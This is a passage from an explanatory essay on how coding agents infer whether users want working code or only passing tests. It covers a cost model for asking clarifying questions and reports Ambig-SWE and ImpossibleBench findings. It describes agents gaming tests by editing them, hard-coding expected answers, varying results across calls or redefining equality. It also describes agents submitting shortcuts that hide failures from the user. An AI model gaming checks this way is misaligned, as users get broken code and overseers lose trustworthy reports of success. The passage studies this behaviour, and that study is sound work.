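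Suppose 90% of users who might make this request want working code and 10% want only passing tests. If both groups are equally likely to say "make the failing tests pass", the probability that a user who says it wants working code is still 90%. Even if the second group is twice as likely to use the phrase, the probability falls only to 90/(90 + 20), or about 82%, so what the agent already knows about users matters more here than the wording.

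The effort of writing an instruction also matters. A user could add that the agent mustn't edit the tests, store the expected answers or change how the program compares numbers, but few people would write all this, and many would never think of it. An agent therefore shouldn't conclude that a shortcut is acceptable just because nobody ruled it out. Harding and colleagues' model also assumes that the speaker knows the relevant facts, whereas the user may not know that one of her tests is wrong.

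### When to ask and when to assume

An agent that is unsure what the user wants can ask her, but questions take time. If her answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(probability that the best guess is wrong) × (cost of being wrong) > (cost of the question).

Suppose a question costs the user five minutes. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Situation | Best guess | Expected cost of guessing | Ask? |
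|---|---|---|---|
| The code has an ordinary fault, and there is a 10% chance that she wants only the passes, in which case a proper repair wastes 20 minutes | Repair the code | 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes | No |
| A test contradicts the written specification, either is equally likely to be wrong, and following the wrong one costs 60 minutes | Either | 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes | Yes |
| Deleting old records would fix the fault, but there is a 1% chance that she needs them, and restoring them would take 5,000 minutes | Delete them | 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 minutes | Yes |

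The agent should sometimes act on the less probable reading, because some mistakes waste much more time than others. Suppose a needless repair wastes 20 minutes, while a shortcut wastes 600 if the user wanted working code. The agent should then repair the code unless it is more than about 97% sure that she only wants the tests to pass. This assumes that the agent has no easier way to find out what she wants. For example, it could check the project's history, which might tell it that she changed the discount yesterday, without interrupting her.

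### Asking in words

The agent could try to find out what the user wants by submitting a shortcut and seeing whether she accepts it. This has the same flaw as pressing the button with no strawberry present. If she sees only that the tests pass, she will be satisfied, and her acceptance will seem to show that she wanted the shortcut.

The agent could ask the person which goal she meant. It could also describe a hypothetical case in detail and from several points of view, as Arbital suggests. If it described only how a plastic strawberry looks from her chair, the description would fool her just as the object does, so the agent also needs to tell her that the strawberry is plastic.

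The agent could model its question on Anscombe's check on what an action is for. It could ask, "If I store the three expected answers, the tests will pass but other orders will still get the wrong total. Would you want that?" If she says no, she doesn't want passing tests for their own sake. The question tells her about the conflict between passing tests and correct totals, which a trial would hide from her.

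Her answer is still the last link in a causal chain, and an agent that wanted a "yes" could phrase the question to get one. So asking in words helps an agent that already wants to know what she meant, but it doesn't make an agent want to know.

### Experiments with missing information

Coding agents seldom ask clarifying questions unless prompted to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software problems and used a language model to write vaguer versions of their full descriptions. Agents worked from the full description, the vague one alone, or the vague one with a simulated user who knew the details. Because agents didn't ask questions by default, even when a lot of information was missing, the researchers required them to ask in the third condition. This raised success by up to 74% over the vague description alone.

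| Model | Success with questions, as a share of success with the full description |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% |

Recognizing when to ask was also difficult. Only Claude Sonnet 4 (89%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were notably accurate at distinguishing vague descriptions from complete ones. Some models also made poor use of the answers. After Qwen 3 Coder had been told which files to change, it often still searched the code for them.

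The vague descriptions left out more than real ones usually do, and the simulated user was always available, so the benefit in ordinary work could be smaller. The questions were also mostly about missing details, such as how the software should behave. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would ask the user if they wanted working code or only passing tests.

Asking more questions isn't necessarily better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about the details that most affected success. An agent that used this model solved 36.8% of 250 vague problems, which was 88% of its success rate with full descriptions. The model asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. It devoted 26.4% of its questions to error information, the most useful kind, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.

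### Tests that nobody can honestly pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what agents do when the tests conflict with the request. The researchers altered the tests for existing coding problems, either by changing one expected result so that a test contradicted the written specification, or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. For example, the tests might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed had taken a shortcut.

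On problems from large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one test's expected result had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. An agent might mistake a changed result for a detail the description left out. This explanation is much less plausible for contradictory tests, since no ordinary function can satisfy both. Agents passed by editing the tests, storing expected answers, returning different results on successive calls, or redefining "equals" so every comparison succeeded. On shorter, self-contained problems with one changed result, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

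Clearer wording sometimes made a large difference. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Agents couldn't do both, so one that passed the tests was still following half of the instruction. Another version didn't ask agents to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still passed them more than 85% of the time. The agents were still aiming at the tests, perhaps because they could see them and received feedback on failures. The strictest version told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

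| Change | GPT-5's rate of passing | o3's rate of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loosest wording, on short problems | from 92% to 1% | from over 85% to 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, on large projects | from 54% to 9% | from 49% to 12% |

Strict wording helped much less on the large projects. Compared with looser wording, it lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tasks from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Ambiguity can't explain the remaining shortcuts, because the strict instructions covered this situation. The agents may have failed to apply the instructions in a long task, or they may have understood them and tried to pass anyway.

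The option to ask for help was much more effective for the OpenAI models than for Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that chose it left the task at once, whereas in the usual set-up an agent whose work failed had to try again, up to ten submissions in all. Across all the models, allowing several submissions raised success on the original, solvable problems from 80% to 83%, but also raised the rate of shortcuts on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

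Hiding the tests reduced shortcuts to almost zero but made agents worse at the original problems, since the tests contain information about what the user wants. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented Claude Opus 4.1's main shortcut, which was editing the tests. It didn't stop agents from storing the expected answers.
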